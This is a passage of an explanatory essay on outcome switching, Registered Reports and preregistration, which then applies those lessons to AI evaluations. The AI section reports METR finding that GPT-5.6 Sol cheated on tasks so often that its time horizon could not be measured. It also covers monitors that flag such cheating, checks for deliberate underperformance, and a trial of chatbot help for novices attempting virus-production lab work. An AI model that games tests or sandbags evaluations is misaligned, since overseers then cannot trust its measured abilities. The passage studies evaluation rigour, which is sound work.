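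Goldacre's post about *JAMA* on the project's blog also appears to contain an error. It said that authors had "never reported" 70 of 105 secondary outcomes, but the final paper counts 78 of 111 as reported. The post probably gave the number reported as the number missing.

Goldacre and another senior member of the team disclosed that they had previously worked with the *BMJ* on a transparency campaign. The journal received the most praise in the project, but it corrected only one of its two misreported trials. Goldacre and colleagues considered the problems in the other trial similar.

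### What changed afterwards

The *BMJ*'s note on REEACT was the only formal correction of outcomes that any of the five journals issued. *Annals* made a more lasting change, to its protocol sharing requirements. It had published one trial with a statement that the protocol was available on request, so COMPare asked for it. The trial's authors passed the request to the drug company Gilead Sciences. *Annals update protocol sharing requirements for trialists, after COMPare finds shortcomings* (Drysdale, 2016) reports that the company would share the protocol only if the group signed a non-disclosure agreement, which would have prevented them from discussing any discrepancies.

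*Annals* corrected the statement after COMPare complained. Since 19 April 2016 it has required authors of clinical trials to submit the protocol with all dated amendments, and it publishes the protocol alongside the article. The editors told journalists that they had planned the policy before COMPare raised its concerns. Readers can now check an article against its protocol and use the amendment dates to see which changes came after the trial began.

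The CONSORT group revised its checklist in 2025. The item on changes now explicitly covers outcomes and analyses that were not prespecified, and authors must say where readers can find the protocol and statistical analysis plan. This makes it harder for authors to claim they misunderstood the rule, but the group still depends on journals to apply the checklist. NEJM was a listed endorser when it told COMPare that it did not require compliance. Goldacre and colleagues had suggested separating journals that endorse CONSORT in principle from those that enforce it.

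COMPare had planned to keep monitoring new trials after the first six weeks, but gave up because of the workload and because journals had rejected most of its letters. Researchers have since tried to cut the workload with language models. One program, RegCheck, finds the passages in a registration and an article that describe the same feature, such as the primary outcome, and shows them together so that a person can judge whether they match.

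Software of this kind could save much of the time that COMPare's students spent searching, but a person would still need to judge the harder cases. A program that looks for similar wording could repeat COMPare's two known errors, and no program could work out from the register what the REEACT team meant by an "ICD-10 depression score". The software would also need an early plan to check against, and 38 of the 67 trials had no public protocol from before the trial began. For those trials, it would have to rely on the register entry, even if the entry was vague.

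Editors are better placed than outsiders to check a paper against its plan, because they can ask the authors to explain a mismatch before publication. COMPare had to be nearly certain of each discrepancy before it wrote to a journal. Publishing a plan makes the comparison possible, but somebody still has to be responsible for making it and willing to act on the result. COMPare did this work without charge and sent 31 letters to the editors of *NEJM* and *JAMA*, who published none of them.

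## Registered Reports: peer review before the results exist

COMPare wrote to journals after they had published an article, when the editors had little to gain from reopening it. With a Registered Report, reviewers judge the plan before the study begins, and editors who accept it promise to publish the results, whatever they are.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in 1966 that reviewers should judge a study by its procedures alone, and a small parapsychology journal offered this kind of review from 1976 to 1992. The modern format started in 2013, mainly in psychology. Chambers (2019), who helped create it, counted three journals offering it at the end of 2013 and 154 at the end of 2018. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) gives a total of 295 journals, only 81 of which had published a completed Registered Report.

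### Two rounds of review

At the first stage, the authors submit their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers ask whether the study can answer the question and whether the plan is detailed enough for another expert to repeat it. They can also ask for changes before the study is run, whereas ordinary review happens after it is over. Many journals set a minimum, typically 90%, for statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect of the expected size.

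If the editors are satisfied, they grant "in-principle acceptance". This commits the journal to publishing the article whether or not the results support the hypotheses, if the authors follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. The authors usually then deposit the plan in a public repository, sometimes under a temporary embargo, before running the study. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, they can make only minor changes after acceptance, and only with the editor's approval.

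At the second stage, the authors submit the same introduction and methods with the results and a discussion added. Reviewers check whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They may not reopen the theory or the methods. If a reviewer notices a design flaw that everyone missed at the first stage, the authors will normally have to discuss it in the article, but the editor cannot reject the article for it. Authors may add analyses they thought of later if they label them as exploratory.

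Editors can still reject a badly conducted study. The plan can include quality checks, such as evidence that participants received the treatment, and editors can reject the article if a check fails. These checks must be set in advance and kept separate from the main outcome, or editors could use them as an excuse to reject a dull result. Rejection at this stage is very rare. Chambers and Tzavella report that it had never happened at three journals where Chambers handled submissions.

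### Why authors have less reason to switch

Suppose a psychologist finds the predicted effect on a secondary outcome but not on the main one. Under ordinary peer review, an editor is more likely to accept the paper if it leads with the secondary outcome. Registering the main outcome beforehand leaves that preference in place and adds only a small risk that somebody will compare the paper with the registration.

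A Registered Report is accepted before the results exist, so switching outcomes can only put that acceptance at risk. Reviewers also have the plan in front of them, in the first half of the manuscript. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that this makes departures easier to spot than when reviewers have to find a separate registration.

However, in-principle acceptance only removes the pressure to please an editor, and authors may still have other reasons to want a positive result. Chambers and Tzavella cite evidence that clinical trials with negative results get between a tenth and a half as many citations as positive ones, and a drug company also has a product to sell. The second review therefore still matters, but for some years readers often could not check it. In 2018, only half of 70 journals with the format required authors to make the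 accepted plan public. *Cortex*, one of the first journals to adopt the format, had left this requirement out of its rules, and later journals copied those rules. By 2021, 87% of 213 journals published the plan or required authors to do so, although nobody had yet confirmed that editors were enforcing the requirement.

### Fewer confirmed hypotheses

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports in psychology that they could find up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles that tested a hypothesis. They found that 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports reported support for their first hypothesis.

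The 96% success rate is hard to believe on its own. A study with 90% power misses a real effect one time in ten, so even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles had been true and every study had that much power, only about 90% should have succeeded. Some failures must have gone unpublished, or some authors must have found a way to report a success.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the format. Chambers and Tzavella, who favour it, raise two other explanations. Authors who know a journal will publish them whatever they find may choose riskier hypotheses, and the format may attract people who were already careful. In addition, about half of the hypotheses in Registered Reports come from replications, and researchers may be more inclined to replicate a finding they doubt.

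The old parapsychology journal, which published studies of claims such as extrasensory perception, offers an unusual test of the first explanation. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman and colleagues compared 25 of its articles that were reviewed in advance with 35 that were not. The articles reviewed in advance reported significant results in 11 of 131 tests (8.4%), compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the others. If nobody has psychic powers, all the hypotheses were false, so neither group of researchers can have chosen riskier ones. The 8.4% is close enough to the 5% expected by chance that luck could explain the difference, but 28.4% is far above it. Differences in topic and date did not explain the gap between the groups. However, the sample was 60 articles from one fringe journal, and the more careful parapsychologists may have preferred advance review.

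In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports, mostly in psychology and health, to two similar ordinary articles. The Registered Reports again confirmed fewer of their hypotheses, roughly half if partial support counts. Matching makes it less likely that differences in subject matter caused the gap, but it cannot show how confident the researchers were when they began.

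A lower success rate in Registered Reports would be no improvement if the studies were worse. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review pairs of articles on similar topics, drawn from 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary articles. The reviewers scored each article on 19 criteria, eight of them before seeing the results. In half of the pairs, the two articles had the same first or corresponding author or came from the same journal, which makes it less likely that any difference in scores arose only because better researchers chose the format. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes the study's design. The Registered Reports had higher average scores on all 19 criteria. The difference was large for rigour of methods and overall quality, but not statistically significant for novelty and creativity.

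Reviewers who said they were sceptical or neutral about the format gave similar ratings. But blinding was only partial, so some may have recognised which articles were Registered Reports. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes the format, also describes the study as observational in *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021).

A randomised trial could separate the effect of Registered Reports from the effect of which researchers choose to use them. Nosek et al. (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, asked the US National Science Foundation to fund one.

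### Preregistration without the promise to publish

Most psychologists who fix a plan in advance post it on a site such as the Open Science Framework, where no reviewer has to approve it, and later submit the finished paper to a journal in the usual way. Nosek and colleagues (2019), in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, argue that this helps researchers and readers tell planned from unplanned analyses, because it reduces flexibility that researchers don't notice in their own work. They admit that it takes practice, and that authors need judgement to report both what they planned and what happened.

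Psychologists often leave part of what they planned out of their published articles. Franco and colleagues could see everything the researchers had measured because they used the plans and data of a programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. *A manifesto for reproducible science* reports that 40% of the published articles omitted at least one experimental condition, and about 70% omitted at least one outcome measure. The omitted measures were much more likely to have shown no effect. Readers of the articles would not have known what was missing.

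Preregistered studies seem to report fewer positive results than other studies, but the gap is much smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two earlier comparisons in psychology. In the first, 64% of results were positive in preregistered articles and 79% in other articles. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. Both sets of preregistered articles included some Registered Reports, which probably lowered the share of positive results, so the effect of preregistration alone may be smaller still. In the second comparison, researchers who preregistered were much more likely to justify their sample size (72% against 29%), but studies with a justified sample size did not have larger samples.

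O'Mahony compared the two practices more directly. She checked 12 Registered Reports and 12 ordinary preregistered articles against their plans, looking for hypotheses added, removed or changed in meaning. She found none in the Registered Reports and some in the ordinary articles. With 12 of each, this can only suggest that the second review makes a difference.

### A paper on rigour that misdescribed its own plan

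In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* on how to produce psychological findings that other researchers can replicate. Four laboratories had spent six years discovering 16 new effects and repeating each other's experiments, according to UC Santa Barbara, where one of them was based. They used large samples, preregistered their studies, and credited these practices for the 86% of replications they reported as successful. One coauthor was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration.

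Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer raised two objections. The first, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), was that the study could not show what caused the high rate because the laboratories had not run a comparison group of studies without the same practices.

*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, raised the second objection. It reported that the laboratories had originally set out to study a supposed "decline effect", one author's idea that studying a phenomenon could make it weaker the next time someone studied it. The laboratories had preregistered that hypothesis and found no support for it. The laboratories' article did not state the hypothesis and left most of those results to the supplement. It focused instead on the replication rate, using measures and analyses that it wrongly described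 as preregistered. The Study 329 article had done much the same.

The Amsterdam magazine *Spiegeloog* searched the project's public files in March 2024 and found an analysis plan for the replications, but none for the claim that rigorous methods had made them succeed.

The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the article in September 2024. One of its reviewers, a computer scientist who had blogged about the case, described the process in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), signed only "Jessica". She had hoped to find some value in the article despite the missing preregistration, but gave up because it used terms such as "original discoveries" inconsistently, sometimes for effects in the pilot studies and sometimes for those in the later confirmatory studies. The article's argument required rigorous methods at both steps, and she found only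 a handful of preregistrations for the pilots. Two reviewers had complained about the lack of detail on the pilots before the article came out.

The authors said they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). One of the two critics, commenting under the reviewer's post, denied that it was a simple mistake. Another commenter noted that journals would have to retract huge numbers of papers if they held every paper to this standard.

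The public plan worked as a register should. It let outsiders show that the article did not match it, and the journal acted within a year. But the editors and reviewers had missed the mismatch before publication. If the laboratories had submitted their study of the decline effect as a Registered Report, the editors would have had to publish the failed result, and the researchers would have had much less reason to look for a more appealing finding.

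### Whether a fixed plan can rescue a poor test

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi, Kellen, Navarro and colleagues, 2020), first circulated as "Preregistration is redundant, at best", divides the case for preregistration into a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, preregistration solves statistical problems, such as the rising chance of a false positive when researchers run many tests. In the weak version, it nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods.

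Szollosi and colleagues reject the strong version, arguing that a test is informative only if the statistical model closely matches the theory. Suppose a psychologist believes that feeling powerful makes people less generous. The theory does not specify how to make someone feel powerful, whether to measure gifts or hours of help, or how large the effect should be. The psychologist registers one combination and finds a significant result. The chance of a false positive is still 5%, but a different combination would have tested the theory equally well, so neither success nor failure provides much evidence about the theory. Szollosi and colleagues also doubt the weak version, because they see little reason why filing a plan should lead anyone to a better theory.

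This is right but incomplete, and defenders of preregistration have largely conceded the point about theory. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019), a reply published by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, accepts that the department's work applying behavioural research to policy is only as good as the theories behind it. The paper defends preregistration as "harm reduction" because it can limit the damage while theories are weak, even if it doesn't improve them.

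A vague theory leaves a psychologist many combinations to try, and a registered plan makes it harder to report only the one that worked.

Lakens (2025), a co-author of the comparison by Scheel and colleagues, is less patient with critics of preregistration. He notes that some of them reject it for opposite reasons, and agrees with another psychologist that most of their objections already have answers.

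Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretability and Credibility of Research Findings?*, doubts that readers need to know what researchers originally planned. He thinks it may be enough for researchers to be open about the finished study and give clear reasons for its hypotheses and analyses. But an author can often give clear reasons for many different analyses, such as different cut-offs for quick answers in reaction-time studies. A reader who sees a good reason for one cut-off cannot tell whether the author tried the others first.

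A Registered Report partly meets the objection of Szollosi and colleagues, because reviewers examine the theory as well as the plan. Chambers and Tzavella advise reviewers to look for an exact link from the theory to each hypothesis, statistical test and possible conclusion. Nobody checks this when a study is only registered. In practice the link is often loose, and Chambers and Tzavella acknowledge that many Registered Reports do not even make clear which hypotheses the authors were testing.

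### Use in medicine

The objection about weak theories matters less in a late-stage drug trial. *Preregistration of exploratory research* explains that such trials often have one main outcome, standard methods and earlier evidence, so the question is usually simple to state. A trial can show that a drug prevents deaths even if nobody understands how it works.

Yet medicine has used the format much less than psychology has. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* found that most journals offering it by late 2021 were in the social and behavioural sciences and neuroscience. The paper's own project was an exception. The journal *eLife* reviewed the plans for a series of repeated cancer experiments before the laboratories ran them, though these were laboratory studies without patients.

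Chambers and Tzavella identify *BMC Medicine* as the first journal to offer a version of Registered Reports suited to clinical trials. Some medical journals, including *Trials* and *The Lancet*, had already reviewed trial protocols, but none promised to publish the results, and *The Lancet* later stopped reviewing protocols. Chambers and Tzavella want every clinical trial to be a Registered Report, and in 2022 they still hoped the major medical journals would take up the idea. Two years later, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* was still arguing for the format in that field.

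One obstacle is time, because the first review usually takes several months and a trial already has to pass review by its funder, an ethics committee and sometimes a regulator. If the journal asks for a change, the ethics committee may have to approve the plan again and may ask for changes of its own. Journals and funders have tried reviewing plans together since 2017, which merges two of these steps. During the Covid-19 pandemic, *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists willing to review plans quickly, aiming to finish the first round in seven days. It had published six completed studies from the scheme when Chambers and Tzavella wrote.

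Drug companies also have less to gain from Registered Reports than academics do. An academic who needs publications benefits from a guarantee that a failed study will be published. A company can usually publish a successful trial without that guarantee, and it may prefer not to publish a failed one.

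## How scoring choices changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

People who test AI models have as many choices to make as people who run drug trials, and a single choice can decide the result. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that runs such tests, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. METR calculated that the model had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. All three figures came from the same attempts at the same tasks and differed only in how METR scored the attempts in which the model broke the rules.

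### What the time horizon measures

METR tests models on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It usually measures a task's difficulty by paying skilled professionals to try it and averaging the times of those who succeed. When it has no reliable timings, it relies on estimates.

Models tend to succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail at tasks that take them days. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results, which gives its chance of success on a task of any length, measured by the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every two-hour job.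 The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so they resemble a new freelancer's work more than an experienced employee's.

Before the main test, METR's staff try the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Using separate tasks lets them adjust the setup freely without tuning it to the main tasks. They then run the model six times on each main task, search the runs for rule-breaking, and have several people review any that look suspicious.

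The measure is least reliable for long tasks, because METR has few of them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the main set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just 5 of the 31. With the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4's fell 57%. METR attributed the shift to having no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, though most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. It now treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

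### Three results from one set of attempts

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test or by using a method the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its usual harness.

| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
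| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The gap is so wide because the estimate depends on a few long tasks, and the model had cheated on several of them. If those attempts count as successes, few failures remain to show the limit of the model's ability, and the curve has to extend far beyond the longest tasks. If METR drops them, it has no results for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

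METR had already used its standard rule in November 2025 to test an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and human reviewers decided that 14 of those were real cheating. METR reported that marking the 14 as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The same rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon by more than 250 hours.

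Because the rule was already public, it determined the headline number. Without it, someone could have made a respectable case for 270 hours to make the model look powerful, or for 11 to make it look safe. Using the same rule each time also allows a rough comparison with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the 11.3-hour figure about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below the newer Claude Mythos.

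But the rule could not make the headline number reliable, and METR said that none of the three results was a robust measurement. Transformer compared them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

The test is meant to show whether the model can do a task, but an attempt in which it cheated doesn't show this. Counting the attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates its ability if it couldn't. Trial statisticians have the same problem with patients who drop out. The protocol of Study 329 specified using each patient's last available score, which settled the calculation in advance but could not show how those patients would have done if they had stayed in the trial.

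Applying the rule also takes judgement. In the 2025 test, human reviewers cleared 13 of the 27 attempts that the monitor flagged. The monitor missed 5% of known examples in an earlier check, so it may also miss some cheating, and a missed case counts as a success. METR thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on its instructions to the model and the wording of the tasks. Another tester could therefore apply the same rule and get a different horizon.

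METR had no number it could trust, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. METR explained this openly but had no public rule for how to weigh such evidence if the main measure failed.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

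### One model, two harnesses

The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched a later model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave it two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

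The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting off the oldest part. ARC Prize considers both useful because the Standard harness shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with its developer's tools.

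ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort and put the best result for each in its summary. This made little difference with the adapter, where scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, but with the Standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The two headline scores also came from different effort levels. At the maximum level, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter.

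OpenAI had been arguing for the second kind of test since July. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the games, the company looked for a reason and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and removed the oldest messages once the history grew long. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

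OpenAI has a fair point that customers use its models with those settings on. But it looked for a fault because the score seemed too low, and a developer has less reason to look when a score seems too high. METR noticed the same bias in its own work. It reviewed failed attempts in the 2025 test and identified seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR kept the lower figure as its main result and called the check "highly biased" because it had examined only the failures.

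OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score, which many people compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses with clear labels, which will help only if people repeat the labels along with the numbers.

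### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Researchers also run psychology experiments on AI models, which involve even more choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. The simulation combined nine models, three background instructions, three distances between the first number and the right answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could defend.

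Vaccaro scored each version on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the first number, to above 1. A researcher could pick results that showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. They could even pick three models from different companies that all showed the effect and present the agreement as a sign that the finding was robust.

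Some of this spread probably reflects real differences in how prone the models are to anchoring. The simulation therefore doesn't measure how far a researcher could push the result for a single model and question. Vaccaro calls it illustrative and takes no position on whether the models really show anchoring. Its main lesson is that researchers can run a new version of an AI experiment in seconds, for pennies. Eight definitions of bleeding could give eight results from one clinical trial because the patients had already taken part, but a new version of the trial would need new patients.

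Vaccaro lists 31 choices open to researchers who experiment on AI models, such as which model version to use and how to treat refusals, and proposes a form for registering them. Most of these choices have a close counterpart in drug trials.

| Choice in a drug trial | Matching choice in an AI test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Metric | Share of tasks solved, or time horizon |
| How to count patients who drop out | How to score doubtful attempts | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |
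| When to measure the outcome | Which version of the model to test | METR received two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three days apart |
| Dose and method of treatment | Prompt and harness | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra |
| When to stop enrolling | Number of attempts and the computing budget for each | One run of a test, or the best or worst of six |
| Which patients to exclude | Which tasks or attempts to exclude | Seven faulty tasks left out, which raised a horizon by 46 minutes |

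### When a low score is the convenient one

A drug company wants its trial to show an effect. An AI developer also wants a high score when it is advertising a model, but it may prefer a low one on a test for dangerous abilities. Several developers have named capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or hold a model back. A score just below the threshold saves them the expense and delay.

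Which scoring rule is cautious depends on the question. Counting cheating as failure is cautious when judging how much a model can be trusted to do, because it gives no credit for work the model didn't do. When judging whether a model could be dangerous, the same rule may hide an ability. In its 2025 test, METR also calculated a less favourable case by counting the cheating as success and removing the faulty tasks. That gave a time horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was well beyond what the test could measure, so it could not provide the same reassurance.

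Chance also gives a developer room to choose. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at half of a certain kind of task, and the model can really solve 55% of them. If the developer tests it on 40 of these tasks drawn at random, the model will solve 22 on average, give or take about three. It falls below the threshold if it solves 19 or fewer, and the probability of that is about 21% by the binomial formula.

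Suppose the developer runs six independent tests of 40 tasks and reports only the lowest score. Each test has a 78.7% chance of reaching the threshold, so all six reach it about 24% of the time (0.787^6), and the lowest score falls short about 76% of the time. The average of the six would fall short only about 5% of the time. The data are the same in both cases, so the reporting rule determines whether extra runs make the test more accurate or more misleading.

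The 76% figure holds only if the six tests are independent, which they would not be if the developer used the same 40 tasks each time. A model that always solved the same tasks would get the same score six times, and the risk would stay at 21%. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model in the example behaved that way, solving the mixed third 65% of the time, its lowest score over six runs would fall short roughly 46% of the time, more than double the risk from a single run.

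Picking the best result distorts the estimate in the other direction, upward. In 2025, METR tested how long a time horizon its tasks could measure by constructing a hypothetical model that matched the best performer on each task. This model's time horizon was about 10 hours, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was less than three. METR noted that this method rewards whichever model got lucky on each task.

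### Fixing a minimum effort

A developer can also get a low score without selecting among results, by making little effort to bring out the model's full ability. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts, more tools, more attempts and sometimes further training. Choosing too small a dose in a drug trial is roughly equivalent, but an AI test has many more settings that can be too low.

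Changing the settings on ARC-AGI-3 tripled one model's score, and other tests show similar gaps. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have a time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's own coding harness, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's. The tasks were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but a tester who used only OpenAI's harness would have thought the model much weaker than it was.

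Readers often can't tell how hard testers tried to get a model's best performance. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that evaluated language models between 2022 and April 2026. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the test date. Of those on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% reported whether that feature was on. Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that stronger settings would have changed any particular result, but most of these papers don't give readers enough information to judge.

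A high score obtained without cheating shows that a model can do a task, but a low score shows only that it did not do the task under those conditions. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the hardest simulated company network of the UK government's AI Security Institute in all 12 attempts. The institute said afterwards that its results show the models' minimum capabilities and not their upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

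A plan for a danger test therefore has to set a minimum effort as well as a metric. It could name at least two harnesses, including the developer's strongest, and set the number of attempts, the computing budget and the working days testers will have. It could also require testers to show that more effort would not have helped much. METR did something like this in 2025, when it gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (small units of text) per attempt, METR's largest budget so far, and found only a modest gain beyond 5 million.

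The plan should set minimum requirements rather than an exact procedure, because a harness registered in January might be obsolete by June. A rule that forbade testers to use a better one would produce the underestimate it was meant to prevent. Testers need to be free to do more than the plan requires, provided they report every configuration they tried.

Even a detailed minimum standard depends partly on the developer's honesty, since the developer knows its model best. In 2025 OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed this was true and said it had not verified it. METR also searched a sample of the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none, but cautioned that the evidence was weak.

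## A randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to test whether chatbots help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to build a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the result in February 2026.

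The group recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks in a real laboratory, using harmless materials and with nobody teaching them the techniques. Three tasks formed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling liquids and a measurement exercise.

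### What the group fixed in advance

The medical editors' rule covers trials that measure effects on health, so Active Site did not have to register this one. It did so anyway on AsPredicted, a preregistration website, before the participants began any activities. The primary outcome was completion of all three core tasks. The group registered a separate statistical analysis plan there after the trial had started, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

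It also registered the times when the statistician would take random numbers from a public source run by a US government agency. Those numbers determined the group assignments, so nobody could redraw the groups until they looked favourable. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the staff who judged their work did not.

Hong and colleagues kept the registered primary outcome and declared two changes that affected it. The planned test relied on an approximation that breaks down when very few people succeed, so they replaced it with an exact test in the analysis plan. They also lowered the threshold for producing a virus to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach the old one. They based the new threshold on what their own staff could achieve, and made the change only after the last session but before they learned who was in which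 group. The lower threshold could only add completions, and the researchers could not have known which group would gain.

COMPare would have counted the outcome as correctly reported because the authors declared and explained both changes. The account of the plan is their own, but they link to both documents, so readers can check it.

### The planned result and the later estimates

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%; p = 0.76). The table separates this result from the others because the authors classed the analysis differently.

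| Analysis | Status | AI and internet | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Planned, primary | 5.2% | 6.6% | p = 0.76 |
| Growing cells, all participants | Planned, secondary | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | Planned, supporting | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 |
| Time to success in growing cells | Planned, exploratory | About 6 days sooner | | p = 0.02 |
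| Success on a typical task, all five tasks pooled | Chosen afterwards | 1.42 times as likely | | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Hong and colleagues built the pooled model because so few people had finished the sequence. It combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. It estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

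The estimate does not depend on nine people, and the three other models that the group tried gave broadly similar pooled figures. But the group turned to it after the main comparison proved uninformative, and its interval includes both no effect and a harmful effect. It also averages over tasks of unequal importance, since performance on the liquid-handling warm-up is weak evidence of whether someone could make a virus.

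In an exploratory count of intermediate steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a participant who gets past an early step is more likely to reach the later ones. On the planned measure of partial progress, one milestone per task, the AI group was slightly behind in producing a virus.

If the researchers had been free to choose their main result after seeing the data, they could have written that AI made novices 28% more likely to succeed at growing human cells, a significant difference, and helped them succeed six days sooner. A summary written for an AI company could have said that novices with chatbots were less likely to finish than novices without them. Both versions would have used accurate numbers. Because the primary outcome was on record, the abstract had to open with the null result, and it labels the 1.4 estimate "post-hoc".

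Hong and colleagues label their results less carefully elsewhere. In their discussion, they write that AI "did improve cell culture performance", although the planned comparison of all participants narrowly missed significance. They also did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, arguing that each measures a distinct skill. A standard correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 1.25%, and even the result for regular attenders would not have met it.

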